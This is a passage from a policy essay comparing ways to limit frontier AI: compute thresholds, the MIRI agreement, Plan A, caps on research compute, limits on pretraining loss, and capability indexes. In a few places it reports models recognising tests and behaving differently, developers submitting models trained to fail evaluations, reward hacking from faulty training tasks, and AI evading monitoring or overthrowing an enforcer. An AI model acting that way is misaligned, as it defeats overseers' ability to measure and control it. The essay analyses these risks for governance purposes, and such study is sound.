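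That is a reason to cap chips, but a cap on wealth would be a poor substitute. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a dollar would buy about 27 times as much computation after a decade. A company forbidden to grow richer could then replace its old chips on the same budget and cut its breakout time from 290 days to 11. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to keep lowering the cap on wealth, the same problem critics foresee with a compute threshold.

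A cap on wealth would also restrict people who pose no threat. A shipping company that doubled its fleet would come no closer to training a forbidden model unless it sold the ships and bought or rented chips. Building its own data centre would take months, and a cloud company could notice if it rented that many chips. To enforce the cap, officials would have to audit the property of every rich person and firm, a larger and more intrusive job than inspecting data centres.

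The growth lost to a general cap could be enormous. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to raise growth rates dramatically, plausibly by several orders of magnitude, and to make much longer lives possible. They also say that some people alive today might survive only if those benefits arrive soon enough. A bright line would delay many of these gains too. But an enforcer with its own superintelligence could share the results with everyone, whereas a general cap would stop people from growing rich on them.

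## The case for a falling line backed by wider controls

An enforcer that doesn't cap wealth still has to deal with better training methods, which let the same amount of computation produce a more capable model each year. It could respond by lowering the line. In *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, published in *Time* magazine, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) proposed that governments limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower that limit over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms.

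Yudkowsky was answering an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought a pause was far too weak. Besides the ceiling, he wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, track every chip sold and enforce the ban worldwide, by military force if necessary. Armies would get no exemption. He considered an exception for AIs trained only on biology, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated the rule.

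He named neither a starting number nor a rate of decline. To hold the best legal model at the same level of ability, the line has to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

line after *t* years = starting line ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

If the line starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency triples every year, the line drops to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and falls below 10²² after a little over four years. The enforcer has to measure each efficiency gain before lowering the line to offset it, so the line is always slightly out of date.

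*Taking control* (2023) gave a number a few months later. It proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above a lower "danger threshold" and no restrictions below that, where most AI development takes place. Two years later, Scher and colleagues, who also expect the line to fall, chose the same 10²⁴. If efficiency tripled in each of those years, the later ban would permit models that would have needed about nine times as much computation in 2023.

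### The MIRI agreement, control by control

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let officials lower the line, but they rely mainly on banning the research that would make lowering it necessary. Their other controls are meant to make the training limit and the research ban enforceable.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can copy and run those whose parameters are public. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further, to prevent large modifications while leaving small ones legal. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would allow about 41 billion tokens of extra training, at less than 0.3 per cent of the computation Meta used to train it originally.

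Developers planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an official list. The agreement's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities, and could grant exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

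Officials could lower the line quickly but might struggle to keep it down. If waiting would endanger security, the head of the technical body could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. If China refused because it thought a lower limit would hurt its companies more than American ones, the old limit would return after 30 days. A singleton would avoid this deadlock, although people would still have Schelling's reason to doubt a limit that had already moved once.

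None of these limits would work if chips could go untracked. Within 120 days, each member country would have to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility and register it. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. Owners would keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, and a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the definition also covers every supercomputer, whatever its use, and could include military data centres that do no AI work.

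Officials would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This would be possible because very few companies can make such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Any factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade AI chips with one another, but officials would normally refuse sales to outsiders. Companies would even need authorisation to sell outsiders ordinary phone and laptop processors.

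Another clause would let the council limit how many AI chips the world produces in a year. The limit would allow enough chips to replace old ones and expand modestly, but not enough for a country to stockpile them and break out quickly. This would be a general cap on computing power, though Scher and colleagues make it optional. They also considered destroying existing chips, which could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but decided that monitoring made this costly step unnecessary.

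Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that owners were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. They could install cameras, measure power use or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require cables too slow for training but fast enough for inference. If no method gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices on the chips are two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site at first.

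The research ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues fear that if efficiency keeps tripling every year, consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. Sudden advances worry them more, because there may be little warning. An enforcer can lower the line in step with a steady trend, but not ahead of an unexpected discovery. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

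They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, which would make it practical to interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. But the test of whether a project "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is what Kaplow calls a standard, and a researcher cannot check it with a single multiplication.

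### Losses that nobody can reverse

Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why supporters of such an agreement are reluctant to wait. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI agreement, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility, according to Barnett | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and greater use of inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI models that can run without human help |
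| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better distributed training; the failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept verification; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are judgements, but they have a clear pattern. Leaders can remove most political obstacles by changing their minds. Scattered chips are harder to deal with, though officials could still find some of them. Methods and models are almost impossible to take back because people can copy them. So if the enforcer lowers a line to offset a published method, it cannot safely raise the line again unless the world has become better at defending itself.

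A global enforcer would not need to persuade states to accept inspections, so some of Barnett's obstacles would not apply to it. But the five in the top row would be just as hard for it to reverse.

Drawing the line too late would lead to much more intrusive controls once a dangerous model existed. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train such a model, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. The enforcer would therefore have to watch small clusters and what people did with them.

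Scher and colleagues could let people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

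Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, require new ones to report their location and keep chip-making in a few countries. They would also fund research on monitoring, make companies report what their models can do, and open talks between the United States and China. Small buyers would find it harder to purchase AI chips and would rent them through the cloud instead. He does not ask governments to halt AI development now. Barnett writes that these steps would impose "relatively small costs today", but he gives no figure. The claim is plausible for tracking, because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But none of these steps would stop algorithms from improving, and he rates that progress as almost impossible to reverse. Keeping restraint possible for long would also require the more expensive controls.

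### Publishing the algorithms instead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, another writer's outline of the plan, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models while people continue to use old ones. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that companies publish their algorithms.

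*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a world in which, roughly, everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher can run. A government that disliked what it saw could raise it with other governments, and they might agree to ban it. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, so no one would have a secret advantage.

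Publishing algorithms also gives them to anyone with hidden chips. Plan A accepts this risk because monitored data centres would contain nearly all the computing power, so a secret project would know the best methods but lack the hardware to use them. Legal AI would keep improving and stay ahead of anything hidden chips could produce. Plan A relies on a lead in computing power, much like the enforcer that could tolerate better algorithms because of its thousandfold advantage.

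New figures from Anthropic cast doubt on this reasoning. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These lower-compute models included some that had advanced the state of the art. The next day backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored chips might already be enough for a dangerous model, or might soon be.

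Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that everything depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. At the speeds assumed earlier, a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 1,000 would take eight years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 but are unsure about one with 1,000. The disclosure therefore makes a medium-sized secret project more dangerous, though it does not put frontier training within reach of a few hidden racks. Each published improvement would further shorten the time such a project needs.

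*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a different gap in Plan A, which explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing but has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. Everyone knows where a line at 10²⁴ FLOP is, even though it may be in the wrong place. Under Plan A, a company could follow every published rule and still not know whether governments would ban its next project.

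The two camps are closer politically than their views on research suggest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either Plan A or the MIRI agreement, which he calls "Plan S".

### Limiting the computation spent on research

A company can obey a limit on training runs and still devote most of its chips to finding better algorithms. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests ways to restrict this research, starting with American companies. Under one option, a company would use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. It would have to publish the code and results of the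 safety research. Because rivals could copy the published work, the company would have less reason to use the safety share to improve its models, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

Another option would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research until about nine months after training. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Even that limit could permit a great deal of danger, because a company that stayed at it for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent.

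In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that each company use at most 15 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say this is most likely not enough, and would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

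A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research lets a company buy as many chips as it likes, but the cap restrains research less as the company's computing power grows. In an example on the proposal's website, a company that faces no limits uses 66 per cent of its computing power for this research. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would be doing as much of the research as before once its total computing power reached 4.4 times its original level. If that total doubled every six months, as Gan assumed for rival countries, this would take about 13 months. To keep research at the lower level for longer, regulators would have to reduce the percentage repeatedly or limit the number of chips.

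They would also have to account for every chip the company owned. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Companies would therefore log all their computing work, classify it and let auditors check the result. Larsen and Dean think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. They admit that the boundary of capabilities research is hard to define, so the auditors would face many of the same borderline cases as officials enforcing MIRI's research ban. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, although nobody yet requires it to.

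### What each plan leaves free

| Plan | What people could still do | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ceiling | Train models below the ceiling; use ordinary computers | Large AI chip clusters; large training runs; untracked chip sales |
| The agreement by Scher and colleagues | Run existing models; train below 10²² FLOP without approval; study particular uses of AI; trade ordinary chips between member countries | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; unapproved training above 10²²; large changes to old models; unregistered clusters; chip exports; research on general AI methods and AI chips; possibly yearly chip output |
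| Barnett's steps for the present | Train and run models; do AI research; rent chips through the cloud | Direct chip sales to small buyers; exports of chip-making equipment; untracked chips; secrecy about what models can do |
| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Run existing models during the pause; afterwards, train models and do research in public | Undeclared computing infrastructure; training during the pause; secret research; robot production; anything else governments agree to ban |
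| The research cap by Larsen and Dean | Buy any number of chips; serve customers; do safety research | The share of computing power spent on capabilities research; secrecy about how companies use their chips |

None of these plans limits personal wealth or the growth of ordinary businesses. A hospital, for example, could keep using the AI it already had, except perhaps under Yudkowsky's proposal, which would close the large clusters that run the most popular models. But the hospital would go without the better AI it might otherwise have had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the surrender of America's lead in AI.

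Plan A's supporters expect enormous growth despite the delay. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, write of "economic growth roughly doubling every year". According to a footnote that a reader quoted below the AI Futures Project's launch post, world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year, and even faster without "severe limits on AI progress and robot production". The estimate comes from the group's own economic model, and no economy has ever grown nearly so fast. Although the plan favours growth, it limits robot production, which would add to growth, as well as AI.

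Moving computing power into safety research also has drawbacks. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the choice between taking that computing power from customers and taking it from capabilities research. Customers lose either way, because slower research delays the better models they would otherwise get. In the main example, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one further percentage point. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that slowing research is not always the least burdensome way to improve safety.

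A global enforcer would remove some of the risks that worry governments today. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the United States could slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. An enforcer with authority over both countries would not need that advantage. Amodei's other objection, that a pause would sacrifice great benefits, would still apply.

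Supporters of a single fixed line can object that these plans have already abandoned it. Under the MIRI agreement, a developer would need permission for any training run above a hundredth of the forbidden amount. A scientist could break the law by publishing a better method, without training anything. Owners would have to register even supercomputers used only to forecast the weather. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions will do little harm outside AI, but expect they may have to be fairly broad within it.

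Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor data centres. They think the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That danger is a reason for today's governments to accept the controls, but a weaker reason to give those controls to a singleton, which would already hold the kind of concentrated power they want to prevent.

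## The case for measuring something other than compute

Both the fixed line and the falling line are measured in training compute. Some critics agree that an enforcer should forbid a few specific things and leave everything else alone, but think training compute is the wrong measure. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argued this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluding that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In her view, regulators who choose a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict what models will be able to do at a given scale.

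Part of her evidence is that small models often overtake large ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months later, has only 8 billion parameters but learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores Llama at 116.6 for general ability and Falcon at 111.3. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally capable, but Llama used about a fifth of the computation. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Falcon and allowed Llama.

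The main source of progress can change too. Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming that more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would produce more capable AI. By then there were signs that pretraining was producing smaller gains, and companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. But a year later OpenAI's pretraining results began to improve faster than ever. A law rewritten in 2025 to suit reasoning models would soon have needed another revision.

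*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is less critical of compute. Like Heim and Koessler, it concludes that compute works best as an easy first screen for developers who may need closer attention. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing one, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. One alternative it mentions is a model's number of users, but nobody knows that until after release, and a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

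### Testing for the dangerous ability

An enforcer could instead forbid any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Evaluators would give a finished model tasks such as breaking into a protected network or troubleshooting work on a pathogen, and compare its results with those of human experts. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recommends a step in this direction. Under its proposal, Congress would have a federal agency define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risks, and update the definition as the technology advances.

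The EU's AI Act already considers capability, but relative to other models. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can avoid the stricter duties by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Hooker also favours thresholds that move with the models on the market. A relative test suits regulators who want to monitor the most advanced models, but whether a model could cause a catastrophe depends on its absolute capability, and some weaker models may also reach the dangerous level.

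A limit set at a fixed ability has a great advantage over a compute limit, because better algorithms do not make it out of date. A model that can design a pandemic virus would be illegal whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or 10²³. But enforcers still have to find that model. If efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. Far more developers will be able to afford it, and inspectors will have to check them all to enforce the same prohibition.

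Tests can also miss abilities. Evaluators see only what they can get a model to do, and someone else may get more out of it with better instructions, tools or extra training. A prohibition would make this problem worse. Companies normally want high scores, but if a model became illegal at a certain score, its developer would want a low one and might submit a version trained to fail.

Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. 机器之心 reported that when Anthropic compared four recent Claude models, the most capable, Fable 5.2, showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Reassuring results are therefore hardest to trust for the most capable models, which most need testing.

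### One score from many tests

A single test soon becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many tests into one score. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Because the tests overlap in the models they cover, new tests can replace old ones without breaking the scale. Its units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition.

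Suppose the enforcer banned models scoring above 150. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1 a score of 150.3 (uncertainty range 148.8 to 152.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6). The ban would cover GPT-5.1 but not Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody could be confident which was more capable.

It is also unclear how much capability a given number of points represents. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ. A rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as one from 85 to 100, because the spacing depends on the statistical model. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, but according to the essay, this might partly reflect how people choose the tests. Since the index is a kind of average, a model that was brilliant at biology but poor at everything else could stay under the limit.

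### Measuring the company

Laws can also sort developers by size. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's law at first included a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but legislators removed it in March 2026 and adopted California's wording.

Officials can read revenue or research spending from a company's accounts before it trains anything dangerous. Research spending also covers the many experiments that a limit on single training runs leaves out. But neither figure shows what the company is building. A new laboratory with billions from investors may have no revenue, while a large company may spend heavily on harmless AI. Someone who stole a finished model would need no revenue or research budget.

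Errors like these are tolerable when size only determines who has to file reports. A prohibition based on size would be much closer to a general cap. If no company could spend more than a set amount on AI research, the limit would stop a hospital group developing diagnostic tools as well as a laboratory pursuing superintelligence. Larsen and Dean's limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research avoids this because it does not restrict a company's size, but it works only because auditors would examine how the company used all its chips.

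### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that lies between compute and tests of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before any further training. For each token in a text it has not seen, the model assigns probabilities to all the possible next tokens. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

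loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. A good predictor can also compress text well, and Pachocki thinks AI's progress comes mainly from training better compressors.

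OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

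Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with a year and a half at the earlier rate.

He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, perhaps developing a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. These limits would become less strict as safety improved, whereas Yudkowsky's ceiling would only come down.

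Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, suits this purpose because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and remains useful as models improve, whereas most tests become too easy. A fall in loss can also be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Better pretraining methods do not weaken a limit on loss the way they weaken a limit on compute, because any method that makes a model predict text better brings it closer to the loss limit.

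*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with using pretraining loss as the measure, all of which Pachocki himself acknowledged. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, and they don't correspond directly to the results of tests that a company can act on. Pretraining loss also leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of what people write is impossible to predict.

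Losses are hard to compare between models partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 1 and 0.65. A shared limit per token would penalise the second model for how it divides text. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. Measuring loss per character would remove most of the difference.

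Choosing a loss threshold is harder. In a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Hooker made the same complaint about compute. Loss accounts for better pretraining methods, but it doesn't show an enforcer where danger begins any better than compute does.

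### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, something AI companies rarely publish. He shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be. He considers it a better guide to ability than total training compute, because much recent progress has come from better algorithms. But he gives three reasons not to rely on loss as a limit.

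He first objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The ability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 reported both sets of figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
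| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. o3 also scored higher on Epoch AI's own index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements.

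Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without making the final product much weaker, either by changing how they finish pretraining or by training the model on a goal other than predicting the next token. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary English would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit on how low a model's loss may go.

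Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a subtler change was cheating or ordinary research. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company could raise it and lose almost no revenue. To lower its score on an ability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had. That discourages cheating only with models that are for sale, because a company could keep a stronger model for its own research and never submit it for testing. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

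Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to get high scores by cheating. The company has linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

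As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through further training in the same period. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19, the next 3.10, and the two largest 2.79 and 2.67. The trend supports him, but four models are a small sample, and he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 had the best score but was also the model most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its score.

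However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that AI monitors can improve too. On balance, he thinks it is riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss anyway, as a first step that developers could improve later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so progress could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit ended. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit only on loss could fail completely.

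### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. According to 机器之心, these include an index of a model's ability after all training is finished and tests of whether it can evade monitoring. Companies would also track how much AI speeds up their research and how much of the work still involves people. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the work deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

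Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, and test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this in principle. Companies would also wait before letting a new model help with AI research, to leave time for tests. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, while its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

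These measurements cover far more of the danger than loss does, but some are hard to turn into a clear legal limit. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attempted this with unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A global enforcer could demand to see everything, but it would still have to decide what the evidence meant. Unlike with a compute limit, a company could not check in advance whether it was within the law.

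### Knowing in time to prevent

The measures that track danger most closely are available last. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it begins. They can forecast its loss by training small models with the same method, then check the forecast as the large run proceeds. But they need a working model to score its abilities or test it for dangerous skills, and reinforcement learning can then change the results.

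A regulator that only has to respond to dangerous models can wait for evaluation results, but an enforcer that has to prevent them from being built cannot. By the time evaluators find that a model can help build a weapon, the developer already has the model, and a thief may have copied it. If the danger is an AI that can overthrow the enforcer, even testing the finished model could be too late.

Forecasts of loss would give an enforcer some warning, but only if it were willing to inspect much more than chips. Inspectors would need the developer's code and data, and would have to repeat some of the small runs to check that nobody had distorted the forecast. They would still learn little about what reinforcement learning might add.

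Another approach is to let developers advance in small steps. The enforcer could allow each training run to use at most twice as much computation as the last model to pass its tests. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would then take seven steps. This works if abilities grow gradually, so that one model shows signs of danger before the next becomes dangerous, but GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic suggests that they may not. Compute alone would also be a poor measure of a step's size, since a better method could produce a large jump in ability with no extra computation.

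So an enforcer that prefers to judge models by their abilities still needs to use compute to choose which runs to inspect before they start. It would set a compute threshold low enough to include every run that might produce a dangerous ability, then use tests to decide which developers could continue. This resembles the MIRI agreement, under which developers need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. As algorithms improved, the enforcer would have to lower this threshold too, or dangerous models would appear below it without inspection.

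## What compute-threshold laws have caught and missed

Governments already use compute thresholds to choose which AI developers to watch, so there is some early evidence of how well a fixed number works. President Biden set the first American threshold by executive order in 2023, and California's has applied only since January 2026. California's threshold has already missed some of the most capable models, while Europe's now covers dozens, many of them far behind the leaders.

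### The thresholds in law

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What developers must do above it | Status in December 2026 | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | The Commission can amend it, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
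| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government | Revoked | While the order stood, the Commerce Department could revise it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclose safety practices and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | A state department advises every year; the Legislature decides |
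| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with California's revenue test | Disclose safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; amended in March 2026 | The legislature can amend the law |
| Illinois's law | A framework similar to California's | Disclose safety practices and report incidents | Enacted | The legislature can amend the law |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ FLOP | Disclose tests, report incidents, accept outside evaluation | A leaked draft that Anthropic is revising | Congress would decide |

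Every threshold in the table triggers duties, and none forbids training.

Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to a ban. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP would not be enough by itself. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

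California's law, SB 53, is narrow partly because broader versions failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that supply computing power. SB 53 applies only to developers. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further to satisfy opponents. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold.

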